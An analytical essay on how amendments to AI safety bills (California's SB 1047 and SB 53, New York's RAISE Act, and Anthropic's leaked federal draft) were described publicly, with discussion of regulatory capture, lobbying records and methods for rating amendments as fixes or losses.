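| Assumption | The deal is better if the chance of a veto is above |
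|---|---|
| The numbers above | 50% |
| The deal is worth only 20, because it mostly repeats California's law | 83% |
| A veto is worth 30, because a new bill has a better chance | 75% |
| Hochul would have signed the June bill unchanged if she had given way | 67% |

A reasonable estimate of the veto risk might be 40% to 70%, a range that includes the break-even point in the first and last rows. The concession was therefore defensible, but the evidence doesn't show that it was necessary. Someone who thinks the final law adds very little to California's should probably have wanted the sponsors to hold out.

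In theory, the sponsors could have kept the June text, which was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, if the legislature had refused to pass the amendment. That would have broken an agreement with the governor, who could then have refused to make similar deals on other bills. There is no sign that legislators considered it. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026), the Senate passed the amendment 58 to 1 in January, the Assembly followed on 11 March, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act therefore seems to have been accidentally in force for the eight days before she signed.

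### The sponsors' defense and the critics' reply

Before the deal, Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* quoted Senator Gounardes saying that New York could lead on AI safety or "cave to the pressure" of technology companies and investors. Afterward, he told City & State that the sponsors had fought back and passed "the strongest law in the country". Bores said they had shown that California's SB 53 was a first step and not a ceiling. Both men were comparing the result with SB 53 and Hochul's first proposal, and they had a good case on that comparison because they had won back the shorter deadline, higher repeat fines, the new office and stricter wording for frameworks.

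Critics compared the rewrite with the bill the legislature had passed. The Public Press called the rewritten act and California's law "nearly indistinguishable in their regulatory effect", and Berman and Oberfield also thought New York's law did not go substantively further. The newspaper underrates the office's power to make rules, which California's law lacks. The rewrite also kept much of the original's core. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the June text, had described it as "centrally a transparency bill", and large developers must still publish their plans and report some incidents. But the critics were right that the bill lost its main limit on what companies could release and most of its early warnings.

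Gounardes did not really dispute this. In a January interview with the Public Press, he said he was happy with the outcome but not satisfied that it was "the end of the conversation". That is a reasonable defense of a concession, and more candid than the sponsors' December announcement, which listed the new terms but not what the legislature would give up for them.

### One newspaper, two readings

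The San Francisco Public Press described the deal in opposite ways within about three months. In late December 2025, it wrote that the sponsors had resisted pressure to copy California, "ultimately preserving its stronger accountability and liability provisions". Early in 2026, it reported that the same two legislators had undone many of the law's key provisions.

Much more of the deal became public between the newspaper's two articles. In December, people could read the June text, Hochul's memo, the sponsors' announcement and news reports about the negotiations. As late as 5 January, Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* noted that the agreed revisions were not yet part of the enacted text. Legislators introduced the Assembly version the next day, and the New York State Senate (2026) printed its own on 8 January, so the second article could quote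 the amendment.

The first reading missed a loss, but the paper could have avoided part of that error. In the autumn, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* had listed three advantages of New York's bill over California's: reports before anyone was hurt, official access to redacted material, and fines of up to $30 million. The sponsors' announcement on signing day already gave the new maximum as $3 million. City & State's report on the signing also listed the release ban among the provisions that had been removed.

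The change to incident reports was much harder to notice. Hochul's memo used California's term "critical safety incident", which was a clue, but did not define it. Readers could not confirm that New York had adopted the injury requirement until the text appeared in January.

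## What the source of an amendment does and does not show

The San Francisco Public Press compared New York's text with California's, asked who had wanted the changes, and called the result "industry-friendly". A request from industry is a good reason to read an amendment closely, because a company that has to obey a law has an obvious reason to want a weaker one. But the request doesn't show what the amendment does, since the same company is often the first to notice a duty that nobody can carry out.

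### How far a request should move a reader

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a rough estimate of how much an amendment's source shows. Suppose a neutral reader thinks an amendment narrowing a bill is as likely to be a loss as a fix, and that companies ask for 80% of losses and 60% of fixes. Out of 100 losses and 100 fixes, companies would have requested 80 losses and 60 fixes. Learning that a company requested the amendment would therefore raise the reader's estimate that it is a loss from 50% to 57% (80 out of 140).

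That is a small move from 50%, and it depends on how often companies ask for fixes.

| Losses that companies request | Fixes that companies request | Chance that a requested amendment is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 20% | 80% |

All these figures are invented, but the bottom row describes Anthropic poorly, since Anthropic asked for repairs as well as cuts in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The row may better describe a group that wants the whole bill to fail. Such a group has less reason to suggest repairs, because a defective bill is easier to defeat.

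A reader learns much more from checking an amendment's text than from knowing who requested it. Suppose nobody can name a defect that the amendment corrects, and that this is true of 70% of weakening amendments but only 10% of legitimate fixes. If the two clues are independent, the chance that the amendment weakens the bill rises from 57% to 90%. A reader who didn't know who requested it would have reached 88%, so knowing the source adds very little after checking the text.

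A company's request for an amendment that would burden the company itself suggests that the amendment isn't meant to weaken the bill. OpenAI's 2026 request for a tougher SB 53 is an example. Such a request can still serve the company, though, if the rule would hurt its rivals more.

### What it takes to show capture

People who point out that industry wanted an amendment often mean something stronger, that industry has captured the lawmakers. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), define capture as regulation that an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and toward its own. They ask anyone who claims to have found it to do three things:

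1. State a model of the public interest that other people can dispute.
2. Show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry acted deliberately in a way that could plausibly have caused the shift.

SB 53's rule on stolen model weights meets the first two conditions, since the September amendments dropped early warnings that the committee had said it wanted. The third condition is harder to establish. Companies and trade groups were lobbying against the bill in those weeks, but they did not ask for an injury requirement in their printed objections, and the Public Press found that nobody in the Capitol had taken credit for the late edits. The evidence that this amendment was a loss is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it was capture.

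A loss can also have other causes. A governor who sincerely prefers lighter rules can weaken a bill without any company's help.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation, from weak capture, where the regulation still helps but less than it could. Even if industry caused every weakening of SB 53, the law would be a case of weak capture at most, because it still requires companies to publish safety plans and report some incidents.

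The best-known study of capture in American AI policy is now mainly of historical interest. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 AI policy experts about what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried mostly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put some goals too far ahead of others. They most often named these channels of influence:

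| Channel | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, or shaping which problems and remedies lawmakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, or influence over researchers | 10 |
| Information management, or controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

These numbers count the experts who mentioned a channel, not how many laws it changed. The interviews also took place before the fights over SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the channel mentioned most often shows a limit of comparing versions of a bill. If a company persuades a sponsor never to propose audits, no later version will show that they were deleted.

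### What the records show

Since then, reporters following individual bills have found more direct evidence, though it rarely links anyone to a specific clause. According to the Public Press, California's lobbying records show that Anthropic spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53, which it endorsed. The spending proves that the company took part, but not which words it wanted. Wiener's communications director told the paper that Anthropic had given technical assistance and that the senator had held discussions with TechNet, a trade group, but did not connect either of them to a particular edit.

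Position letters are more useful because a reader can match an objection in the letter to a change in the bill. They can still mislead, since a legislator may have made the change for another reason, and a company may ask in private for more than it puts in a letter.

In New York, the money is easier to see. Leading the Future, a political action committee, had more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. That was the committee's total, not its spending on this bill. According to the Public Press, the committee campaigned for three months to change the RAISE Act, gave money to Hochul's reelection campaign and attacked Bores, who was running for Congress. A second group backed by Andreessen Horowitz, the American Innovators Network, spent more than $100,000 on digital ads and sent New Yorkers text messages in the weeks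 before Hochul's deadline.

People who wanted a strong RAISE Act also gave money to Hochul. In October 2025 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her that was attended by prominent AI experts and engineers and raised nearly $250,000. She also raised money in San Francisco with the help of Ron Conway, a main backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who heads Tech:NYC. Both groups had lobbied against the bill. Taken alone, the San Francisco event makes the case for bought influence look much simpler than it is.

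The most direct evidence of pressure comes from Gounardes, who told the Public Press that the sponsors "felt a lot of pressure from the VC [venture capital] community" during the negotiations. That helps meet Carpenter and Moss's third condition. But the governor's office, which insisted on California's approach, had other reasons to want it, including wanting state laws to match.

Copied text is the hardest evidence to deny, but it mostly shifts the question of who wanted the wording to another state. New York took its injury requirement from California, so anyone asking who wanted that wording has to find out who wanted it in the California legislation.

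### What stays hidden

The Public Press asked Wiener for documents about his contacts with industry during the drafting of SB 53. He did not respond, and legislative officials declined to release any, citing an exemption in California's Legislative Open Records Act for lawmakers' correspondence. The documents might show who asked for the injury requirement, or they might contain nothing relevant.

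In New York, neither the governor nor the sponsors have published the drafts from their negotiations.

Because so much is hidden, finding no request is only weak evidence that an amendment is a fix. If only half of all company requests in the first example become public, 60 of the 100 losses and 70 of the 100 fixes have no known request behind them. An amendment with no known request then has a 46% chance of being a loss, barely lower than the 50% for all amendments in the example.

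In December 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered a partial explanation of SB 53's late changes. He said that Anthropic had prepared a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to the bill, and that Wiener later had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be at least neutral. The news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) published his full statement in Chinese translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). If he is right, some of those amendments were concessions. But he was defending his company's record, and he did not name the other company or the clauses.

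### Anthropic's leaked draft

A reader who can't find out who asked for a change might rely on reputation instead and trust a company that has usually supported safety rules. In 2025 Anthropic's reputation with bill sponsors was about as good as a regulated company's can get. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* reports that Wiener said it could be hard to tell where many AI companies would come down on safety, then added "Never Anthropic".

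On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out its main terms:

- The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
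- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and report imminent risks within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
- Federal law would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not laws on child safety or civil rights.

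The draft did not amend an existing bill, so most critics compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed in July with Lori Trahan as an original cosponsor. That bill also requires independent audits and incident reports and sets uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

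*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. FRONTIER sets standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft lets them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That fear is reasonable when companies choose and pay their own auditors, and minimum standards would limit how far the competition could go. Hashim also credited the draft with good rules on company security, and with covering containment failures and automated AI research better than FRONTIER did.

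FRONTIER was itself a disputed standard. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it grew out of a June draft that a safety group had already criticized for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Judging Anthropic's text weaker than FRONTIER therefore does not show whether either bill would protect people well.

#### The power to block a model

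The worst dispute was over the courts. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, now general counsel at Encode, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm of not blocking the model. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry". A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway, since Commerce would have to prove the danger, but a clause requiring it would have removed the doubt.

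Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the court's role in a reply that appears in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency but also wanted a guard against abuse, and he accepted that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model at once and argue about it in court afterward.

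Amodei later argued for involving the courts on other grounds. According to 凤凰网, he said that officials with arbitrary power over releases often follow no rigorous procedure and may approve models more leniently, while officials who must justify their decisions, for instance to a court, tend to be stricter. This may be true, but it supports requiring Commerce to justify a block, not requiring it to win in court before the block takes effect. A short emergency block, followed by a court hearing within days, would still make officials justify their decisions and would cover more emergencies.

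The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted in June that Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over its blacklisting as a supply chain risk. Hashim concluded that the company was protecting itself. But a company that has been subject to such a power may also know better than others how officials can misuse it, so the motive doesn't show whether the safeguard was too strong.

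Cimino defended the 50-person threshold by saying it came directly from California law. The number does come from California's SB 53, but there it helps determine which risks a company must plan for and report. In the draft, it would determine when the government could stop a model, so a risk to 40 people could never qualify. Copying a number into a clause with a different purpose can change its effect. Cimino did say it was probably time to reconsider the thresholds.

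#### State laws and later updates

According to Hashim, the draft mostly resembled FRONTIER on state laws, but it would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law. The comparison with existing law is more informative than the one with FRONTIER, because existing law would remain in force if Congress passed nothing.

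The draft can also be compared with Anthropic's own earlier statements. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that the company had told Congress in June not to block state AI rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that regulators "should have the ability to update rules as needed". Yet the draft never let Commerce set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model, so on this point the company's earlier position supports its critics.

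Within days, Cimino promised to revise the language on state laws. He said it should make clearer that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model.

Amodei went further in his December statement. By 凤凰网's account, he took responsibility for two mistakes, presenting the text as if it were a complete bill and making its override of state law too broad. He said he had not read it because the company had meant it as a quick translation of its published framework, not as a serious attempt to pass a law. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation. He said the company would support internal risk assessments, mandatory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to an employee's, waiting periods to slow AI systems' work on their own successors, and the power to hold back unsafe models. Federal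 rules would serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

Most of that list comes from an essay he had published a week earlier (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). His explanation of the draft is plausible, since the company had published the framework months before. But members of Congress could have used the text regardless of what its drafters intended, and supplying the first wording is a way of setting the agenda.

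Anthropic's record was a poor guide to this draft, because it suggested a rule that regulators could update and the draft did not include one. The record is still some evidence of what the company may support next, and the five measures make that easier to check against particular bills.

### Why people choose the wrong label

Sponsors have to defend the final bill to voters and may need the same governor's signature next year. The Public Press wrote that Wiener "put a positive spin" on SB 53, and the RAISE sponsors' announcement left out what they had given up. Such statements can mislead readers about what changed without being false.

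Advocates have an incentive to exaggerate the harm an amendment does, because they need people to call their legislators quickly and a careful account of a mixed amendment is unlikely to prompt calls. Opponents of regulation also have an incentive to exaggerate. Gounardes joked that text messages in New York warned that the RAISE Act would "destroy rainbows, and cookies and chocolate". An advocacy group that sponsored a bill may instead play down what the bill lost, because it wants credit for the law.

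Companies and governors prefer words that make a change sound minor. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Hochul asked for "certain clarifications" and that an Anthropic spokesperson said its draft contained "sensible policies". They may believe these descriptions, since a lawyer who has spent months worrying about a vague duty can easily see its removal as a clarification.

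Journalists have to fit all this into a headline. For the same draft, the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), a Bloomberg story, is neutral and gives no hint of a dispute. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) asked in its full headline whether 50 people could be "put at risk" before the government could stop dangerous AI. The draft does contain that threshold, but a reader could easily think the government would have to wait for casualties, when the draft would have allowed it to act on an imminent risk.

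Statements that go against the speaker's own interest or argument deserve more weight. Examples are Gounardes's admission that he lost the argument over incident reports, and Hashim's praise for parts of Anthropic's draft in an article attacking it.

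## How often amendments are mislabelled

With incentives like these, people probably mislabel amendments often, but no study appears to have measured how often they do it with AI bills. Researchers would have to judge a set of amendments and then compare their verdicts with how people described the amendments at the time.

Most research on AI bills has not examined how often amendments are mislabelled. *AI Watermarking* (2026) codes the requirements of 43 bills on marking AI-generated material, seven of which became law, but doesn't track how the bills changed. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) comes closer by following one bill on AI training data disclosure through a legislature. Opponents complained about vague terms, technical feasibility and trade secrets, and the committee cut the required disclosure from "a description" to "a high-level summary". Later amendments limited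 the bill to generative AI and exempted uses such as operating aircraft. The paper connects objections to changes, but it doesn't measure whether people described the changes correctly.

The European Commission presented a package of changes to EU digital laws as simplification. An analysis for a parliamentary committee found in February 2026 that the changes tend to weaken standards for data protection and the supervision of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Independent study by European Parliament confirms accusations of “deregulation”*. The analysis covers only one package, so it doesn't show how often such labels are wrong.

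### How many amendments are technical

Political scientists have coded thousands of amendments to laws on subjects other than AI, usually to find out who controls a legislature. Their results give a rough idea of how many changes are minor.

Shephard and Cairney's *The Impact of the Scottish Parliament in Amending Executive Legislation* found the largest share of minor changes. It classified all 9,081 amendments to the government bills that the parliament passed between 1999 and 2003. Of the 6,105 amendments that succeeded, 58% corrected typing errors or followed automatically from another amendment, and 38% clarified the text or added detail. The remaining 4% changed a bill's substance or tone.

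*Does the Executive Dominate the Westminster Legislative Process?* (Russell, Gover and Wollter, 2016) draws on 4,361 amendments to 12 government bills and more than 120 interviews. A related article, *Actors, Motivations and Outcomes in the Legislative Process*, reports that 69% of the government's amendments had little policy substance.

In the European Parliament, by contrast, Tsebelis and Kalandrakis found fewer than 30% of amendments insignificant, according to Koenig and Poeter (2001). Koenig and Poeter also cite Amie Kreppel's finding that technical amendments are more likely to be adopted, which gives anyone proposing an amendment a reason to call it technical. *Legislative Procedures in the European Union* (Tsebelis, Jensen and colleagues, 2001) is related but isn't about labels. It uses the history of some 5,000 amendments to compare Parliament's power under two procedures.

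These figures differ partly because the studies counted different things. Ministers moved 93% of the successful Scottish amendments, mostly to tidy up their own bills, whereas the European Parliament was changing proposals that the Commission had written. The studies also used different thresholds to separate minor changes from important ones. None of the percentages can be applied to California or New York.

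A technical change is also not the same as a fix. A coder reading quickly could misclassify SB 53's injury requirement for stolen weights as a clarification. And a substantive change can make a bill stricter, as the audits added to SB 53 in July 2025 did.

The British studies also show that the name on an amendment is a poor guide to who wanted it. Scottish ministers moved 219 of the 250 successful substantive amendments, or 88%. But Shephard and Cairney traced 62 of those to concerns that other members had raised earlier, which cuts the ministers' own share to 63%. At Westminster, 60% of the government's substantive amendments followed pressure from members outside the government. A study that sorted amendments to AI bills by official author would often misidentify who wanted them.

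### Whether coders agree

To test its coding, the Scottish study also had a second trained person code 933 of the amendments without seeing the original codes. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance.

Agreement between coders (kappa) was 0.98 on whether an amendment had passed, but only 0.68 on whether it was technical, a matter of detail or substantive. Even when the original coder repeated part of the work, agreement was just 0.77. Coders of AI bills should expect lower agreement than this, because deciding whether a change fixes a real defect, and whether a narrower change would have fixed it, is harder than recognizing a typing error.

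At Westminster, a colleague checked each researcher's codes. This catches slips but doesn't show how often two people coding independently would agree.

### Rating changes as stronger or weaker

LobbyPlag, a project by data journalists and the student group europe-v-facebook.org, rated proposed amendments to the EU's data protection law by whether they would strengthen or weaken privacy, which is closer to the question about AI bills. According to futurezone's *Lobbyplag shows*, the team analyzed more than 3,100 amendments. Austria's members of the European Parliament proposed 193 of them, and LobbyPlag rated 100 as strengthening privacy, 57 as weakening it and the rest as neutral. Ruohonen (2019), in *David and Goliath*, uses LobbyPlag's ratings of 2,179 amendments to show that left-wing and Green members mostly proposed to strengthen the law, while the other parties mostly proposed to weaken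 it.

In 2015 the project used leaked documents to rate 151 changes by national governments. It found that 132 of them (87%) lowered privacy protection and the other 19 raised it. The LobbyPlag team wrote on gutjahr.biz that 40 of the changes would probably have taken protection below the 1995 standard.

Those ratings don't separate losses from fixes. Under the rules described in The Irish Times' *Ireland in top three EU countries for undermining data privacy*, a change counted as lowering privacy if it gave companies a limit or an exception, or if its wording was ambiguous. An amendment that excused lost couriers from a break-in report would therefore have counted as weakening. The team acknowledged that "not every limitation of the right to privacy is bad". If its ratings were otherwise accurate, the share of losses was at most 87% and could be much lower.

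LobbyPlag began by looking for text that legislators had copied from lobbyists. Horten (2013), in *EU privacy lobbying amendments*, objected that such lists put every corporate amendment in the "bad" category. She pointed out that a striking number of amendments came from campaign groups, and that some of Amazon's might deserve credit.

Environmental researchers have studied more carefully whether amendments strengthen or weaken a law. The dataset *European Parliament Environmental Amendments, 1999-2009* scores 7,094 amendments to 113 laws for environmental ambition and importance. *In the eye of the storm?* (Burns 2019) reports that Parliament rarely adopted weakening amendments in that period. When it did, it was making exceptions for countries joining the EU, for particular sectors such as the military, or for geographical conditions. Some of those exceptions may have been legitimate fixes,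 but the scores alone can't show which.

For later laws, Burns scored each of 75 proposals as a whole on a five-point scale, so weakening and strengthening changes could offset each other. Parliament weakened one proposal by letting cadmium batteries stay on the market for another year, but also extended it to cover mercury batteries. Burns judged that the two changes cancelled out, so the score stayed the same. A study that scored SB 53 this way could report no change even though the bill had lost its early warnings about stolen models.

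### Public labels in four disputes

The verdicts on the four American bills can be used to count mislabelled amendments, but the sample is very small. The table includes a label only if a named person, group or news outlet applied it to a particular change. An explanation that a change solved a problem counts as calling it a fix. The table leaves out labels for whole packages, such as Wiener's "very reasonable amendments", because a package can contain both fixes and losses.

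| Change | Who called it what | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: "reasonable care" standard | Calvin: fix | Fix | Moderate |
| SB 1047: most fines only after harm | Calvin: fix; thezvi: loss | Loss | High |
| SB 1047: injunctions | Consumer Watchdog: loss | Made stricter | High |
| SB 1047: harm "materially enabled" by the developer | Calvin: fix | Fix | High |
| SB 1047: Frontier Model Division abolished | Calvin: fix | Loss of published incident reports | Moderate |
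| SB 53: stolen weights reportable only after injury | Public Press: loss | Loss | High |
| SB 53: contractors lose whistleblower protection | Encode: fix; Public Press: loss | Loss | High |
| RAISE: incidents reportable mostly after injury | Hochul: fix; Gounardes and Public Press: loss | Loss | High |
| RAISE: ban on risky releases removed | Hochul: fix; City & State: loss | Loss | High |
| RAISE: lower fines | Public Press, December 2025: no loss | Loss | High |
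| Colorado: impact assessments removed | EPIC and Rodriguez: loss | Loss | Moderate |

This gives 17 labels for 11 changes. Ten match the verdicts, six are missed losses, and one is a false alarm, Consumer Watchdog's mistaken report about injunctions.

| Type of speaker | Labels | Correct | False alarms | Missed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors and groups backing the bill | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
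| Governors | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Outside advocates and bloggers | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Journalists | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

This count includes no companies because they rarely labelled individual finished amendments in public. They wrote instead about clauses they wanted changed or about a whole bill.

Five of the six missed losses came from people who had to sign or defend the bill, which fits their incentives. But these disputes were chosen because they were contested and well documented, so they may not be representative of AI bills in general, where most amendments never attract a newspaper article. The verdicts also aren't blind, because anyone who has followed these disputes knows who said what.

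Even if the cases were typical, there would be too few to estimate error rates precisely. Six of the 14 labels concerning losses were wrong (43%). Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples, gives a 95% interval of 21% to 67%. For false alarms, one of three labels was wrong, which gives an interval of 6% to 79%. The real uncertainty is larger because the formula assumes the labels are independent, and four of these labels come from one document, Calvin's overview.

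The results also depend on small scoring decisions. Calvin was often reporting the sponsor's reason for a change, which is not quite the same as calling it a fix. Excluding his four labels lowers the missed losses from 6 of 14 to 4 of 12. The table leaves out thezvi's description of the reasonable care standard as "more relaxed", because a fix can relax a standard too. Counting it as a false alarm would double the number of false alarms.

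A count of public labels leaves out losses that nobody mentioned. For example, the committee's list of thirteen changes to SB 53 omitted the one that limited special whistleblower protection to employees in safety roles. If most losses go unmentioned, the count will miss most of the problem.

### A critic who is always alarmed

A larger sample would still be misleading if researchers reported only how often each speaker was right. If 70% of contested changes are losses, a critic who calls every change a loss will be right 70% of the time without reading any of the bills.

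A second critic, unlike the first, reads the amendments. Out of 100 changes, 70 weaken the bill, and he recognizes 56 of them. He also recognizes 21 of the 30 legitimate fixes.

| | Always says "loss" | Reads the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 70% | 77% |
| Losses recognized | 100% | 80% |
| Fixes called losses | 100% | 30% |

The overall scores are only seven points apart, but the second critic is far more useful. When he calls a change a loss, he is right in 56 of 65 cases, or 86%. The first critic is right no more than 70% of the time, which she could match by calling every change a loss, since 70% of them were. A study therefore needs to report false alarms and missed losses separately.

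The same problem makes constant reassurance look accurate. A Scottish minister who called every successful amendment technical or a matter of detail would have been right 96% of the time, but wrong about every change of substance. In the small table of AI amendments, 8 of the 11 changes were losses, so calling every change a loss would have been right 73% of the time. The actual labels were right 59% of the time, but that doesn't make constant alarm a good policy, because the table contains so few fixes.

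### When coders seem to agree

Agreement between coders can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose two coders each judge 40 amendments, with these results:

| | Coder B: loss | Coder B: fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: loss | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| Coder A: fix | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 23 | 17 | 40 |

They agree on 28 of the 40, or 70%, which sounds respectable. But coder A says "loss" in 25 cases and coder B in 23, so they would often agree even if both were guessing. The chance that both say "loss" is 25/40 × 23/40, or about 36%. The chance that both say "fix" is 15/40 × 17/40, or about 16%. Together that makes 52% agreement by luck. Kappa compares the agreement beyond luck with the most that was possible:

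*kappa = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = about 0.38*

By the guideline that Shephard and Cairney use, anything below 0.40 is poor.

The gap between percent agreement and kappa grows when one answer is much more common. If two coders both say "fix" for 35 amendments, both say "loss" for one, and disagree on four, with each saying "loss" for two of those, they agree 90% of the time. Kappa is only 0.28, because two people who said "fix" that often would agree nearly as much by chance. A study of ordinary amendments, most of them minor, could easily produce this result.

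Unreliable coding also makes speakers look less accurate than they are. If the coders' verdicts are wrong 15% of the time, a speaker who labels every amendment correctly will appear to be wrong 15% of the time.

### A study that could settle the rate

A good study would start with every amendment to every AI bill in several states, including bills that failed. It would need to count amendments carefully, because one decision can require edits in ten places. Russell and colleagues grouped related amendments, which reduced their 4,361 to 2,050 distinct proposals. In California, the legislature prints a whole new version of the amended bill, so researchers would also have to divide each version into separate changes themselves.

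The sample would have to be large. Estimating a rate to within ten percentage points takes about 96 independent cases. If only 4% of changes were substantive, as in Scotland, researchers would need about 2,400 changes to find 96 substantive ones, and more than that to find 96 losses. A sample that size is realistic, since the Scottish study covered 9,081 amendments. To save time, coders could examine every change that looks substantive and a random sample of the rest. They would need the random sample because a loss can look like a clarification.

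Coders should not know who proposed a change or what anyone said about it. They could receive the old and new clauses in random order, marked only A and B, and decide which test cases each one covers. They would learn which clause came later, and what defect its defenders said it fixed, only after deciding. Two people would code each change independently, ideally one who has worked for AI companies and one who has worked for safety groups. Some coders will recognize a famous bill such as SB 1047, so they should say when they do, and the researchers should check whether those verdicts differ from the others.

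The researchers should publish their criteria before they start, including the test cases, the evidence needed to show a defect, and a rule for calling a change "unclear". They should also state how low kappa can fall before they decide not to report a rate. Otherwise they might keep adjusting the definition of a loss until the results look sensible.

A separate team that hasn't seen the verdicts would collect the public labels, recording what sponsors, companies, advocates, officials and journalists said about each change and when they said nothing. It should also note whether the text was public at the time, because a reporter who repeats a signing memo before the wording exists is easier to excuse than one who ignores the printed bill.

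Later events can partly check the coders' labels. If coders said that an amendment removed a certain kind of incident from a reporting rule, a real incident can show whether they read the text correctly, as the break-in at Hugging Face did for SB 53. An incident can't show whether the amendment was needed to fix a defect, but a court ruling can help if another state enacted wording close to the old clause and a company challenged it. However, companies choose which laws to challenge, and many cases end without a ruling on the disputed clause, as xAI's lawsuit in Colorado might. Researchers could use the few rulings they get to see whether their coders were too quick to believe or dismiss claims that a clause was unconstitutional.
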